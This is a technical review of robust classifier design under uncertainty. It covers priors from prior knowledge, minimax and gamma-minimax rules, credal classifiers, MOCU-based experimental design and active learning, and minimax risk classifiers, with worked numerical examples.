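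Prior knowledge mattered most when the training data had no labels. In the cell-division simulation, 60% of the samples were normal, so labelling everything as normal would give an error of .40. With 30 unlabelled points, the OBC with Jeffreys' prior had an error of .471, and it barely improved with 150. With MKDIP-E, the error was .341. Unlabelled data may reveal two groups of cells, but a prior that treats both classes alike gives little indication of which group is cancerous.

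### Priors from equations and from mutations

Knowledge about how a system changes over time can also supply a prior. Zollanvari and Dougherty (2016), in *Incorporating prior knowledge induced from stochastic differential equations*, consider objects measured at several times, such as a trait of a species over the course of its evolution. A stochastic differential equation describes how the trait drifts and how strongly random shocks disturb it:

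> dX = (A X + a) dt + B dW

The terms A and a describe the drift, B sets the size of the shocks, and W is a continuous random walk. Because the equation is linear, the measurements at any set of times are jointly Gaussian if the starting value is fixed or Gaussian. The equation determines their means and covariances, so the designer can use existing OBC theory for Gaussian classes.

For one trait measured at five times, an unrestricted Gaussian distribution has 5 means and 15 variances and covariances. If the trait is pulled back towards a fixed level, receives random shocks and has settled into its long-run behaviour, three numbers determine all 20: the level, the strength of the pull and the size of the shocks. A designer who is unsure of the equation can centre the prior on these means and covariances and give it the weight of only a few observations.

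Zollanvari and Dougherty compared their classifier with a quadratic discriminant, which estimates all the means and covariances from the data. They warn that their classifier may do worse for some distributions in the uncertainty class.

A prior can also describe real differences between patients. *Optimal cancer prognosis under network uncertainty* starts with a known healthy gene network and lists the networks that a few mutations could produce. The probability of l mutations is proportional to γ^l, and all networks with the same number of mutations are equally likely. With γ = .5, two mutations are half as likely as one. Since patients have different mutations, researchers could in principle check this prior by counting them.

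Even a correct prior does not guarantee a useful classifier. In the cell-division network, 21 single mutations were harmful enough to include. The task was to predict which of four prognosis classes a patient was in from one snapshot of gene activity. The OBC had an error of .657 to .680, depending on which gene the treatment targeted, compared with .75 for random guessing.

Error can also vary widely between networks even when the average is low. For one artificial set of 43 networks, the overall error was low, but the classifier was almost always right for 10 of the networks and almost always wrong for another 10, so the low average doesn't help a patient with one of the latter networks.

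Karbalayghareh and colleagues assumed the constants of their priors when they classified cells by gene activity over time. For the probability that a gene switches at random, they used a beta prior with a mean of about .01, because biologists expect this probability to be small. Raising the mean to .03 or .05 increased the error, while following the cells for longer reduced it towards zero. These results show how difficult the task is under each prior, but not what happens if the designer uses one prior and the cells follow another.

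### False assumptions about the classes

A designer can be wrong about the form of the distributions as well as the weights on them. The second part of Dalton and Dougherty's 2013 work covers the properties and performance of the OBC. According to Karbalayghareh and colleagues, its tests included cases where the designer made false assumptions about the covariances or wrongly assumed the classes were Gaussian.

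The damage from a false assumption depends heavily on the problem. Suppose the designer assumes that two equally common Gaussian classes have the same spread, but class 1 is more spread out. With plenty of data, the OBC puts a single threshold halfway between the class means.

| True means | True standard deviations | Error with the false assumption | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 | .147 | .146 |
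| 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 | .500 | .258 |

In the first case, the false assumption does almost no harm because the means separate the classes well. In the second, the classes differ only in their spread, so the assumption discards the only useful information.

A false assumption can even help when the sample is small, if it leaves fewer parameters to estimate. This may be why the OBC with a shared covariance did better on the breast cancer data described earlier, although data from two kinds of tumour are unlikely to have exactly the same covariance.

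More data can correct a prior that gives the true state too little weight. In the medical test, suppose B is true. With a prior of .7 on A, a typical sample of about 5 people is enough to bring the probability of A below .40, where "always 1" becomes the best choice. With an overconfident prior of .99 on A, it takes about 21 people, some 16 more.

But data cannot correct a prior that leaves out the true state altogether. Suppose the population is really in a third state, C:

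| State | Bin 1, class 0 | Bin 1, class 1 | Bin 2, class 0 | Bin 2, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | .15 | .35 | .35 | .15 |

The Bayes classifier for C is "1 then 0", with an error of .30. A designer who considers only A and B will become increasingly certain of A as data accumulate, because A fits the data better than B, and so will settle on "always 0", which has an error of .50. The Bayesian error estimate is also wrong, since it approaches .40, the error of "always 0" in state A. A majority vote in each bin would find the right classifier.

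A Dirichlet prior on all possible bin probabilities would avoid this problem because it excludes no state. But it would need more data than a prior on two states if one of those two were the true state.

### Average performance with a limit on the worst case

In *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952), Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise, the restricted Bayes rule. It minimises the average risk under the prior, but only among procedures whose worst-case risk is below a limit the designer sets.

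In the medical test with a probability of .9 on A, "always 0" has the lowest average error, .430, but its worst-case error is .70. Limiting the worst-case error to .50 rules it out and leaves "0 then 1", which has an average error of .445 and a worst-case error of .45.

Randomising can improve slightly on "0 then 1", both on average and in the worst case. The randomised minimax classifier gives a high reading label 1 with probability 6/7 and has an error of .443 in both states. Lowering this probability towards 0 gives any compromise between this classifier and "always 0". At 1/3, for example, the average error is .435 and the worst is .60.

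Hodges and Lehmann's limit can also express how far the designer trusts the prior. Suppose the designer minimises

> r × (average error under the prior) + (1 − r) × (worst error)

where r is the degree of trust. In this example, "always 0" is the best choice only if r is above about .95. With any less trust, the designer should use the randomised minimax classifier. The protection is so cheap here that even slight doubt about the prior justifies it.

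### Minimax over a set of priors

A designer may be willing to call A probable without committing to an exact probability. Gamma-minimax handles this by using a set of priors, denoted Γ. It finds each classifier's average error under every prior in the set and chooses the classifier whose highest average is lowest. The table gives each classifier's highest average error for three ranges of the probability of A.

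| Probability of A | Always 0 | Always 1 | 0 then 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 to .95 | .430 | .585 | .448 | Always 0 |
| .80 to .95 | .460 | .585 | .448 | 0 then 1 |
| 0 to 1 | .700 | .600 | .450 | 0 then 1 |

Gamma-minimax is the same as IBR if the range contains a single value, and the same as unrestricted minimax if the range runs from 0 to 1. Here, a range of .80 to .95 already gives the same choice as the range from 0 to 1.

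In this example, the Bayes error for a mixture of A and B is highest when A has weight 6/7. If randomisation is allowed, any range of weights that includes 6/7 therefore gives the randomised minimax classifier, and any other range gives the IBR classifier for the value in that range closest to 6/7. This is the same saddle-point argument as in minimax filtering, with priors in place of spectra.

The designer still has to defend the ends of the range, which is usually easier than defending one number. But a range that is too narrow may exclude the right prior, and one that is too wide brings back the pessimism of minimax.

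In filtering, Allan and Cohen (2019), in *Parameter Uncertainty in the Kalman–Bucy Filter*, avoid a sharp boundary between priors or states that count and those that do not. They repeat the complaint that minimax estimators are too pessimistic, because an often arbitrary uncertainty class may include very implausible models. Their method still looks for the worst case, but it first subtracts a penalty that grows as the model becomes less plausible. For a classifier, the same idea would be to minimise

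> max over θ of [ γ_θ(ψ) − penalty(θ) ]

In the medical test, suppose A has no penalty and B has a penalty of .10. The penalised errors under A and B are then .40 and .60 for "always 0", and .45 and .30 for "0 then 1", so the designer chooses "0 then 1". If the penalty for B is above .25, the designer chooses "always 0".

Allan and Cohen suggest that, instead of using a prior, the designer could base each model's penalty on how much worse it fits earlier data than a reference model does. Their filter updates the penalties over time, which requires solving a nonlinear partial differential equation and takes more computation than ordinary robust filters. They illustrate the method with a numerical example but leave a thorough comparison with existing filters to later work.

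### Classifiers that may return several classes

The rules so far always return one label, even when reasonable priors disagree about it. A credal classifier returns every class that no other class dominates. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every prior in the set.

Suppose the probability of A in the medical test is between .80 and .95. For a low reading, class 0 is more probable whenever the probability of A is above .40, so the classifier returns class 0. For a high reading, the more probable class changes from 1 to 0 when the probability of A rises above 6/7. Since 6/7 is within the range, the classifier returns both classes, and the doctor knows to order another test.

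Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested a credal version of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They asked whether the cases to which the credal version gave several labels really were harder to classify. They used 18 public data sets, trained on half of each, and deleted 5% of the feature values at random.

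The credal classifier returned a single class in 91% of cases. Ordinary naive Bayes was right in 83.2% of those cases, but in only 48.4% of the cases where the credal classifier returned several classes. Naive Bayes was less accurate on the second group in every data set. Its overall accuracy of 80.5% does not show this difference.

The probabilities that naive Bayes already calculates apparently don't always give a designer the same warning. In one medical data set with 67 training cases, the credal classifier returned both classes whenever naive Bayes gave its preferred class a probability below 75%. Naive Bayes was no better than a coin toss in those cases, even when it reported a probability of around 70%. In a data set of emails with 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned one class for about 40% of the emails that naive Bayes classified with a probability of 50–55%. A probability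 near one half can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any evidence, and a probability calculated from a single prior doesn't show which.

The main danger is excessive caution. Corani and Zaffalon also tried a version that makes no assumption about why values are missing and considers every way of filling them in. It returned a single class in only 33% of cases. In the other 67%, naive Bayes was right 74% of the time, so the credal classifier gave several classes in many cases where a single answer would have been correct. On data sets with more than two classes (8.8 on average), it returned an average of 6 classes when it did not return just one.

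A credal classifier is more useful when the decision can wait. A doctor who can order another test loses little by leaving a case open, but an automatic system that has to act at once still needs one of the other rules to choose among the remaining classes.

### Does knowledge from a small sample require a prior?

Dougherty and Dalton reply to the objection about priors by arguing that small samples cannot produce scientific knowledge without prior assumptions. They argue that whether a classifier is scientific depends on knowing how often it will be wrong about future patients, not on where it came from. In their example, the statistician Harald Cramér thinks of a classifier for prostate cancer while sailing on the Baltic, and it would be perfectly good if its error were low.

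Researchers have to estimate that error from data, and the estimate is of little use unless they know how accurate it is. When the sample is small, they usually train and test on the same data. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the unknown feature-label distribution, and the few guarantees that hold for every distribution are far too weak. Researchers must therefore rule out some distributions in advance. For example, with Gaussian classes that share a known covariance, leave-one-out estimation becomes less accurate as the classes overlap more, so guaranteeing a given accuracy requires assuming a limit on the overlap.

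Dougherty and Dalton argue that if researchers have to make assumptions anyway, they might as well state them as a prior and use them for both the classifier and its error estimate.

The weak point is the step from "train and test on the same data" to "assume something about the distribution". There is another way out, and Dougherty and Dalton give the formula for it themselves. If researchers keep m objects out of the training and use them only for testing, the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true error is at most

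> 1/√(4m)

for every distribution. It requires only that the test objects be random draws from the population.

| Total sample | Used for training | Kept for testing | Bound on the error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 15 | .129 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | .071 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | .050 |

With 200 objects, the leave-one-out bound was .506, which is useless. Setting half of them aside gives a bound of .050 without a prior. Dougherty and Dalton use this method in the breast cancer test described earlier, where the 245 patients left out of training give a bound of .032.

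Their answer is that splitting a small sample leaves too little data to train a good classifier. That is true, but it is a different claim. It means that without a prior, the classifier whose error we can estimate may be mediocre. This may be acceptable with 200 objects, but with 30, the researchers would have to train on 15 and their estimate of the error could still be off by .13, so the case for a prior is strong.

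They also point out that the Bayesian bound given earlier, 1/√(4n), is tighter than this one, because n is the whole sample and the designer can still train on all of it. But that bound is guaranteed only if the prior is right. In the example with the omitted state C, the designer expects an error of .40 however large the sample, but the true error is .50. On 100 new people, the classifier would typically make about 50 mistakes instead of the expected 40, a difference of two standard deviations.

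Dougherty and Dalton insist that a scientific model must make predictions that agree with observations. By that standard, a prior needs testing too, and an error estimate calculated from the same prior does not test it. The evidence for the pathway priors in lung cancer is convincing because at least 233 patients were left for testing in every repetition. A clinic with 34 patients in total could use the same priors, but it would have to rely on someone else's larger data set for evidence that they work.

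## Measuring the cost of uncertainty and choosing what to learn next, 2013 onwards

A robust classifier makes the best use of what the designer already knows. Sometimes the designer can learn more before choosing a classifier, by running a laboratory study or paying an expert to label more samples. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much error the uncertainty causes. Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2013) introduced the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU) to measure this in *Quantifying the Objective Cost of Uncertainty in Complex Dynamical Systems*.

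### What uncertainty costs

MOCU is the expected extra cost of using the IBR operator instead of the optimal operator for the true state:

> MOCU = E_θ[ γ_θ(ψ_IBR) − γ_θ(ψ_θ) ]

where ψ_θ is the optimal operator for state θ. The difference in brackets is the regret, which the designer averages over the prior. Since the operator with the lowest average cost also has the lowest average regret, MOCU is the smallest expected regret that any operator can achieve, as Boluki and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper.

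In the two-bin medical test, the IBR classifier "0 then 1" has a regret of .05 in state A and .10 in state B. With a prior of .7 on A,

> MOCU = .7 × .05 + .3 × .10 = .065

A designer who learned the true state would reduce the average error from .435 to .370. This reduction of 65 errors per 1,000 patients limits how much the information is worth.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which depends only on the probabilities of the states. For the medical test, the two measures compare as follows:

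| Probability of A | Entropy (bits) | IBR classifier | MOCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .72 | Always 1 | .040 |
| .40 | .97 | Always 1 or 0 then 1 | .080 |
| .50 | 1.00 | 0 then 1 | .075 |
| .80 | .72 | 0 then 1 | .060 |
| .95 | .29 | Always 0 | .020 |

Entropy is the same at .20 and .80, but the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU) is 50% higher at .80. MOCU is highest at .40, where the designer is indifferent between two classifiers.

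MOCU is zero when the same operator is optimal in every possible state. Suppose the designer replaces B with a state in which the four joint probabilities are .45, .25, .20 and .10. Class 0 is more probable in both bins, as it is in A, so "always 0" is optimal in both states. If the two states are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum of one bit, but MOCU is zero.

Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2021), in *Quantifying the Multi-Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, give a similar example with two goals. The designer chooses a number x to minimise a weighted sum of α₁(x − γ₁)² and α₂(x − γ₂)², where α₁ and α₂ are unknown. If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 5, the best x is 5 for any α₁ and α₂, so MOCU is zero. If γ₁ is 2 and γ₂ is 7, the best x depends on α₁ and α₂, so MOCU is positive. When the relative importance of the two goals is also unclear, Yoon et al. average MOCU over the possible weightings.

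### Choosing an experiment

An experiment changes the prior into a posterior, which has its own IBR operator and its own MOCU. The designer does not know the result in advance, so the rule is to average over the possible results and choose the experiment with the lowest expected remaining MOCU:

> best experiment = arg min over experiments ξ of E_ξ[ MOCU after seeing the result of ξ ]

Suppose a study of the medical test's population reports either A or B, and is right with probability .8 in both states. It reports A with probability .7 × .8 + .3 × .2 = .62. The probability of A then rises to .56/.62 = .90, and the designer switches to "always 0". If the study reports B, the probability of A falls to .14/.38 = .37, and the designer switches to "always 1". "Always 0" has a regret of .40 if B is true, and "always 1" has a regret of .20 if A is true, so

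> expected remaining MOCU = .62 × .097 × .40 + .38 × .368 × .20 = .052

The study is therefore worth .065 − .052 = .013. The next table compares it with studies of other accuracies.

| Chance that the study is right | Information about the state (bits) | Classifier after a report of A, B | Expected remaining MOCU | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 | .10 | 0 then 1, 0 then 1 | .065 | 0 |
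| .8 | .24 | Always 0, always 1 | .052 | .013 |
| .9 | .46 | Always 0, always 1 | .026 | .039 |
| 1.0 | .88 | Always 0, always 1 | 0 | .065 |

The least accurate study gives some information about the state but has no value by itself, because the designer would keep the same classifier after either report.

The designer can rank experiments by how much each reduces the IBR operator's expected cost. This doesn't require knowing the optimal cost in every state, because the average of those costs, .370 here, is the same before and after any experiment.

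The early applications were to gene networks. In *Efficient experimental design for uncertainty reduction in gene regulatory networks*, the operator is an intervention on one gene, and its cost is the long-run probability that the cell is in an undesirable state. The designer has to decide which of several unknown parameters to measure first. Boluki and colleagues extended the method to experiments with errors and to other kinds of decision, such as choosing an additive and its concentration to minimise the energy lost in a shape-memory alloy. Each experiment in this example is a run of a very slow physical simulation, so the designer wants as few as possible.

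### The older value of information

Decision theorists had long used the same quantities under other names. MOCU is the expected value of perfect information, which is what a decision-maker gains on average by learning the true state. The .013 in the example is an expected value of sample information, the gain from an imperfect experiment. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) describes the two frameworks as similar. Boluki and colleagues themselves place MOCU within Dennis Lindley's general 1972 scheme, in which one chooses an experiment and then makes a final decision. MOCU mainly linked these existing ideas to robust operators and to priors on physical or biological models.

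They also show that two popular search methods are special cases. The knowledge gradient is a method for finding the best of several options, such as candidate drugs, when each has an unknown reward. The designer has Gaussian beliefs about the rewards and can make noisy measurements of one option at a time. The next option to measure is the one that maximises

> E[ highest expected reward after the measurement ] − highest expected reward now

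If the cost is the negative of the reward, the IBR action is the option with the highest expected reward, and minimising the remaining MOCU gives exactly this rule. Efficient global optimization follows if the measurements have no noise and the final choice must be an option already measured.

MOCU-based design is more flexible because the experiments don't have to be trials of the options themselves. For example, a biologist can measure how two genes interact in order to choose a drug. The uncertainty is also about the underlying system, where scientific knowledge usually applies, rather than directly about the rewards.

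Boluki and colleagues compared the MOCU method with the knowledge gradient on a reward that was a quadratic function of one input, with 20 possible inputs. Each of 1,000 simulations started with four random measurements, then added five selected by the method being tested. The knowledge gradient did better before the first selected measurement, but the MOCU method did consistently better afterwards. The two rules are identical when the beliefs about the reward are the same, so this advantage must come from how those beliefs were represented. The MOCU method averaged over the unknown coefficients and noise level, while the knowledge gradient used a more general model with fixed estimates of its constants.

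### Choosing which samples to label

In active learning, the designer has many unlabelled objects and pays for labels one at a time. Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021) applied MOCU to this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier*. They showed that the resulting rule is the same as expected loss reduction, an existing method that selects the object whose label is expected to reduce the classifier's error most.

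The first example has one feature, x, between −4 and 4. Near x = 4, the probability of class 1 is somewhere between .59 and .99. Near x = 0, it is between .40 and .60. A method designed to gain the most information about the model chooses points to label at the ends of the range, where the uncertainty is larger. But the correct prediction at x = 4 is class 1 whatever the exact probability, so the MOCU rule chooses points in the middle. Over 1,000 simulations, the MOCU rule did best at first. After about 100 labels it became inefficient, because it had stalled in some simulations, where no single label was expected to improve the classifier even though it was not yet optimal.

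The medical test shows how this happens. A single study that is right with probability .7 is worth nothing, so a designer who considers only the next study would never run the first one. Two independent studies of this kind do have value together. If both report A, the probability of A rises to .93 and the designer switches to "always 0". If both report B, it falls to .30 and the designer switches to "always 1". The expected remaining MOCU is .051, so the pair is worth .014, slightly more than one study with an accuracy of .8.

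On a plot of MOCU against the probability of A, each classifier corresponds to a straight line segment. The average of the posterior probabilities always equals the prior probability, so if every possible result leaves the probability on the same segment, the average MOCU is unchanged. This can happen with a class label because it has only a few possible values, and there may be none that would change the choice of classifier. The knowledge gradient avoids this problem because a Gaussian measurement can be arbitrarily extreme, so there is always some chance that it will change the choice.

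The stall also affects when to stop. Boluki and colleagues suggest ending the experiments when the expected reduction in MOCU falls below a threshold. With the .7 studies, the expected reduction is zero at the start, so the designer would stop there, with an MOCU of .065. Boluki and colleagues note that the one-step rule is not optimal for a fixed number of experiments, and that dynamic programming can plan several steps ahead. This takes more computation because the number of possible sequences of results grows quickly.

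### Rules that keep going

Zhao and colleagues instead changed the measure. Let K(x) be the amount by which the classifier's expected error at x exceeds the average lowest possible error there. MOCU is the average of K(x) over the objects. Their weighted MOCU is the average of

> (1 − c·K(x)) · K(x)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. This function is curved, so a result can have value even if it does not change the classifier. For a rough illustration, apply it with c = 1 to the overall MOCU in the medical test. The initial value is .935 × .065 = .06078, and the expected value after one .7 study is .06070. The reduction is tiny, but it is enough to make the designer choose the study over one that could never help.

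For two classes and a finite number of objects and states, they proved that the classifier converges to the optimal one if the prior does not exclude the true state. A small constant c keeps the rule close to ordinary MOCU, which is good for the first few labels, while a larger c gives more weight to the long run.

They tested the rule on data about 403 students, of whom 224 had high or medium knowledge of a subject and 179 had low or very low knowledge. They divided two features into 16 bins and drew 150 students from each class as candidates for labelling. The prior was evenly balanced in eight bins, with the weight of 20 imaginary students. It favoured the wrong class by 5 to 2 in the other eight.

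The ordinary rule stalled because of the constants in the prior. In a balanced bin, the first label decides the prediction, and a second could at most restore the tie. In a misleading bin, reversing the prediction takes four labels of the correct class, so the first has no value by itself. After eight labels, one for each balanced bin, the ordinary rule can therefore no longer rank any student above another. Over 150 repetitions, the weighted rule reached the optimal classifier with fewer labels than any competing method.

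Zhao and colleagues designed this prior to be misleading. When they used a uniform prior, or one that favoured the correct class, the ordinary rule did best and the weighted rule performed similarly. The modification is therefore mainly useful when the prior is wrong or the designer can obtain many labels.

The proof does not extend to three or more classes. In their counterexample, the most probable class has a probability of .4 whatever label the designer observes, and only the probabilities of the other two classes change. K stays at .02, so the weighted rule stalls too. Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, proved convergence for any finite number of classes with a different modification. In the formula for MOCU, they replaced the probability of the most probable class with

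> (1/k) log Σ over classes y of exp(k · p(y|x))

which is close to the largest probability when k is large but changes whenever any of the probabilities does. In their simulations, k = 10,000 led to the same poor long-run performance as ordinary MOCU, and k = 1 was much like trying to learn everything about the model. Values of 10 and 100 worked better than either. The disadvantage is that this rule can still ask for labels when MOCU is already zero and no further label could improve the classifier.

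Tan, Du and Buntine (2021), in *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced the classification error with a score for the predicted probabilities, such as the logarithmic score. A label that makes these probabilities more accurate has value even if no predicted class changes. But the designer may again request labels at places like x = 4 in the earlier example, where the probability is uncertain but the predicted class is not. Those labels are wasted unless doctors will use the probabilities as well as the class.

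### Computing time

To choose one candidate to label, the designer has to recalculate the classifier's expected error for every possible label of every candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 states, this takes on the order of a billion operations. *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design* (2020) reduces the work by fitting a quickly computed approximation to the loss for each design and refining it at selected points.

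*Neural Message Passing for Objective-Based Uncertainty Quantification and Optimal Experimental Design* (2022) uses a neural network to speed up the MOCU calculation for a group of oscillators that the designer wants to synchronise. Each experiment tests whether one pair synchronises without help. Ideally, the designer recalculates the expected remaining MOCU after every test. Ranking all the pairs once at the start takes less computation, but it doesn't account for what can be learned about the remaining pairs from the first results.

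### Recent designs and the risk of a wrong model

Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), two of whom were among MOCU's originators, extend the idea to decisions with safety limits in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*. They choose the experiment that leads to the lowest expected cost of the final decision, which must also satisfy constraints such as a safe drug concentration. The designer can require the constraints to hold for the average parameter values, with a chosen probability, or on average over the worst part of the posterior.

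They proved that if the constraints depend on only some linear combinations of the parameters, learning about the rest does not affect the choice of experiment. In tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses, many more experiments were nearly optimal when judged by their value for the decision than when judged by total information. A researcher who cannot take a blood sample at the ideal time may therefore lose little by taking it at another. So far the method covers only a single experiment chosen in advance, and only convex decision problems.

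All these calculations assume the true state is in the uncertainty class. In the earlier example with the omitted state C, the designer becomes certain of A as data accumulate. MOCU falls to zero, as if nothing were left to learn, but the error of "always 0" is .20 higher than the best classifier's.

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, make a related criticism of experimental design for decisions in general. They found that such methods can quickly become confident in decisions that fail when conditions change slightly. In their method, a doctor first names the variables that might shift, such as a patient's cholesterol, and by how much. The method values each treatment by its worst outcome within that range, then chooses the query expected to reveal most about which treatment has the best worst outcome.

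In a simulation with three possible decisions and 500 test cases, this method had better average and worst-case results under such shifts than five alternatives. It had an advantage because the shifts were of the kind it was designed to handle. The alternatives included a method for identifying the best decision, but not MOCU itself. The method also protects only against shifts in variables that someone has named, so it would not reveal a missing state like C.

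## Worst-case rules with uncertainty sets built from data, 2007 to 2026

The minimax filters of the 1970s and 1980s protected against a set of spectra that the engineer specified in advance. Classifier designers usually have a sample of labelled objects, and later worst-case methods use it to construct the set of distributions to guard against. These methods need no prior, but the designer has to decide how far the true distribution might be from the sample.

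### Unknown class shares

Training data often contain the classes in the wrong proportions. Labels for one class may be cheaper to obtain, or the proportions may change after training. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, designed neural networks for this problem. The networks learn from data to tell the classes apart, but the designer still supplies the range of possible class proportions.

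Let s be the share of class 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates on the two classes. Its overall error is

> (1 − s)·e₀ + s·e₁

For a fixed classifier, the error is a straight line in s, so the worst error is at one end of the range. If any share is possible, the worst error is the larger of e₀ and e₁. The minimax classifier therefore makes the two equal when possible.

For example, suppose a measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in healthy people and 2 in people with a disease. The table gives the minimax threshold for three assumptions about how common the disease is.

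| Assumed share with the disease | Threshold | Error if 10% have it | Error if 20% have it | Error if 50% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 2.10 | .070 | .122 | .279 |
| 5% to 20% | 1.69 | .079 | .112 | .212 |
| 0% to 100% | 1.00 | .159 | .159 | .159 |

If 10% of people have the disease, a classifier designed to allow for any possible share has more than twice the error of one designed for 10%. Allowing for shares from 5% to 20% adds only .009 to the error.

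The pessimism can be much worse when the classes have unequal costs. In one data set from the 2007 paper, 6% of an insurance company's customers are buyers. Approaching a non-buyer costs 1, and approaching a buyer earns 17. The minimax classifier never costs more than .02 per customer, because it approaches hardly anyone. Its regret reaches 16.32 when every customer is a buyer, which means it approaches only about 4% of them.

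Alaiz-Rodríguez and her co-authors therefore minimise the worst regret. This is easier than it sounds, because the designer doesn't need to know the lowest possible cost for every class share. A classifier's cost is a straight line in s and the lowest possible cost is a curve that bends downwards, so the gap between them is largest at one end. At each end there is only one class, and the best classifier simply names it. The worst regret is therefore the largest value, over the classes, of

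> (average cost on objects of the class) − (cost of a correct decision for that class)

Minimizing the worst regret gives the ordinary minimax classifier if correct decisions have the same loss in every class and the classes can occur in any proportions. In the insurance example, it gives a very different classifier, with a worst regret of .92. That classifier finds about 95% of buyers but also contacts 87% of non-buyers.

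Training the network alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the weights for the current guess at the class shares, by scaling how strongly each class's examples influence the network. The second raises the guessed share of any class with above-average regret. The process settles when the regrets are nearly equal.

They also tested a version in which the designer knows a lower limit for each class share. The next table gives the highest regret within those limits for three networks: one trained for the original class shares, one for every possible share, and one for the correct range.

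| Data set | Original shares | Every possible share | Correct range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance customers | 2.33 | .77 | .17 |
| Page layout, five classes | .37 | .15 | .10 |
| Munich credit | .22 | .38 | .13 |
| Australian credit | .03 | .64 | .03 |

For both credit data sets, preparing for every possible class share was worse than ignoring the uncertainty. The range for Australian credit was still fairly wide, requiring only that one class make up at least 20% of cases and the other at least 25%. Choosing a sensible range is therefore still necessary when using regret.

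### Maximum entropy and familiar classifiers

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, built the whole set from the sample. Their set contains every distribution that meets two conditions:

- The features have exactly the same distribution as in the sample.
- The average product of the features and the label, coded as a number, is within a margin ε of the sample average.

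The set is convex, so under mild conditions the best classifier for the least favourable distribution is also the minimax classifier, as in filtering. Farnia and Tse find that distribution, for any loss, by maximising the lowest expected loss achievable from the features. With logarithmic loss, this lowest expected loss is the conditional entropy of the label given the features, so they call the method the principle of maximum conditional entropy.

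The number of variables in a direct search over the distributions would grow exponentially with the number of features. Farnia and Tse avoid this by solving the dual, an equivalent problem with one weight for each condition on an average. Solving it is a standard way of fitting a linear model to the sample, with a penalty of ε times the size of the weights.

With logarithmic loss, the worst-case rule is logistic regression. With squared loss and a limit on the size of the target, it is linear regression, including the ridge and lasso versions. Adjusting the penalty in one of these methods therefore also changes the size of an uncertainty set.

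With the error count as the loss, the method gives a less familiar classifier. Code the label y as −1 or 1, let a·x be the linear score, and let z = y(a·x), which is positive when the score has the right sign. The training loss for each example is

> max{ 0, (1 − z)/2, −z }

A support vector machine instead uses max{0, 1 − z}, which is never smaller than the minimax loss. For example, a wrong answer with z = −1 adds 1 to the minimax loss and 2 to the support vector machine's.

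Farnia and Tse compared this "minimax SVM" with seven other methods on six data sets, training on 70% of each and repeating the test 1,000 times. It had a lower error than the ordinary support vector machine on five of the six, for example 17% against 22% on census data. On the sixth, a chess data set, its error was 7% against 3%. They chose the strength of an extra penalty by testing different values on held-out training data, so the results do not test an uncertainty set whose size came from statistical theory.

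The worst-case error in this method is also not a guaranteed upper limit on the error for future objects. The uncertainty set contains only distributions over the feature values in the sample, and new objects, such as new patients, will usually have other values. The true distribution is therefore outside the set, however wide the margins on the averages are.

### Minimax risk classifiers

Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2023), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, dropped the condition that the features must have the same distribution as in the sample. The designer chooses m functions Φ₁ to Φ_m of the features and the label, and calculates their sample averages τ₁ to τ_m. The designer then chooses a margin λᵢ for each average. The uncertainty set is

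> all distributions p with |E_p[Φᵢ] − τᵢ| ≤ λᵢ for every i

A minimax risk classifier has the smallest worst-case error over this set among all classifiers, including those that choose labels at random. To find it, the designer solves a convex problem with one weight μᵢ for each function:

> minimise 1 − τ·μ + φ(μ) + λ·|μ|
>
> where φ(μ) = max over x and non-empty sets of classes C of [ Σ over y in C of Φ(x, y)·μ − 1 ] / |C|

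Here |μ| is the list of the weights' absolute values and |C| is the number of classes in C. The minimum is the worst-case error. The classifier gives label y to an object x with probability at least Φ(x, y)·μ − φ(μ). The definition of φ ensures that these lower bounds never sum to more than 1.

The minimum is an upper bound on the error under every distribution in the set, including the true one if the set contains it. For an object x whose true label is y, the probability of a mistake is at most 1 − Φ(x, y)·μ + φ(μ). Under any distribution in the set, the average of each Φᵢ differs from τᵢ by at most λᵢ, so averaging this bound shows that the error is at most 1 − τ·μ + φ(μ) + λ·|μ|.

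Although the search covers every possible classifier, the solution depends on the features only through weighted sums of the chosen functions. A deterministic version always picks the label with the highest score Φ(x, y)·μ, and its error is at most twice that of the randomised version.

For example, if a medical test gives a low or high reading, the four functions can indicate the four combinations of reading and class. The next table gives each combination's share of a sample and the best weights when all four margins are equal.

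| | Low, healthy | Low, ill | High, healthy | High, ill | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | .40 | .10 | .15 | .35 | |
| Weights, λ up to .10 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | .25 + 2λ |
| Weights, λ from .10 to .15 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | .35 + λ |
| Weights, λ above .15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .50 |

With a margin of .05, τ·μ is .25 and φ(μ) is −½, so the worst-case error is 1 − .25 − .50 + .10 = .35. The classifier labels low readings healthy and high readings ill, which is wrong for 25% of the sample. In the worst case, each of the two kinds of mistake is 5 percentage points more common than in the sample.

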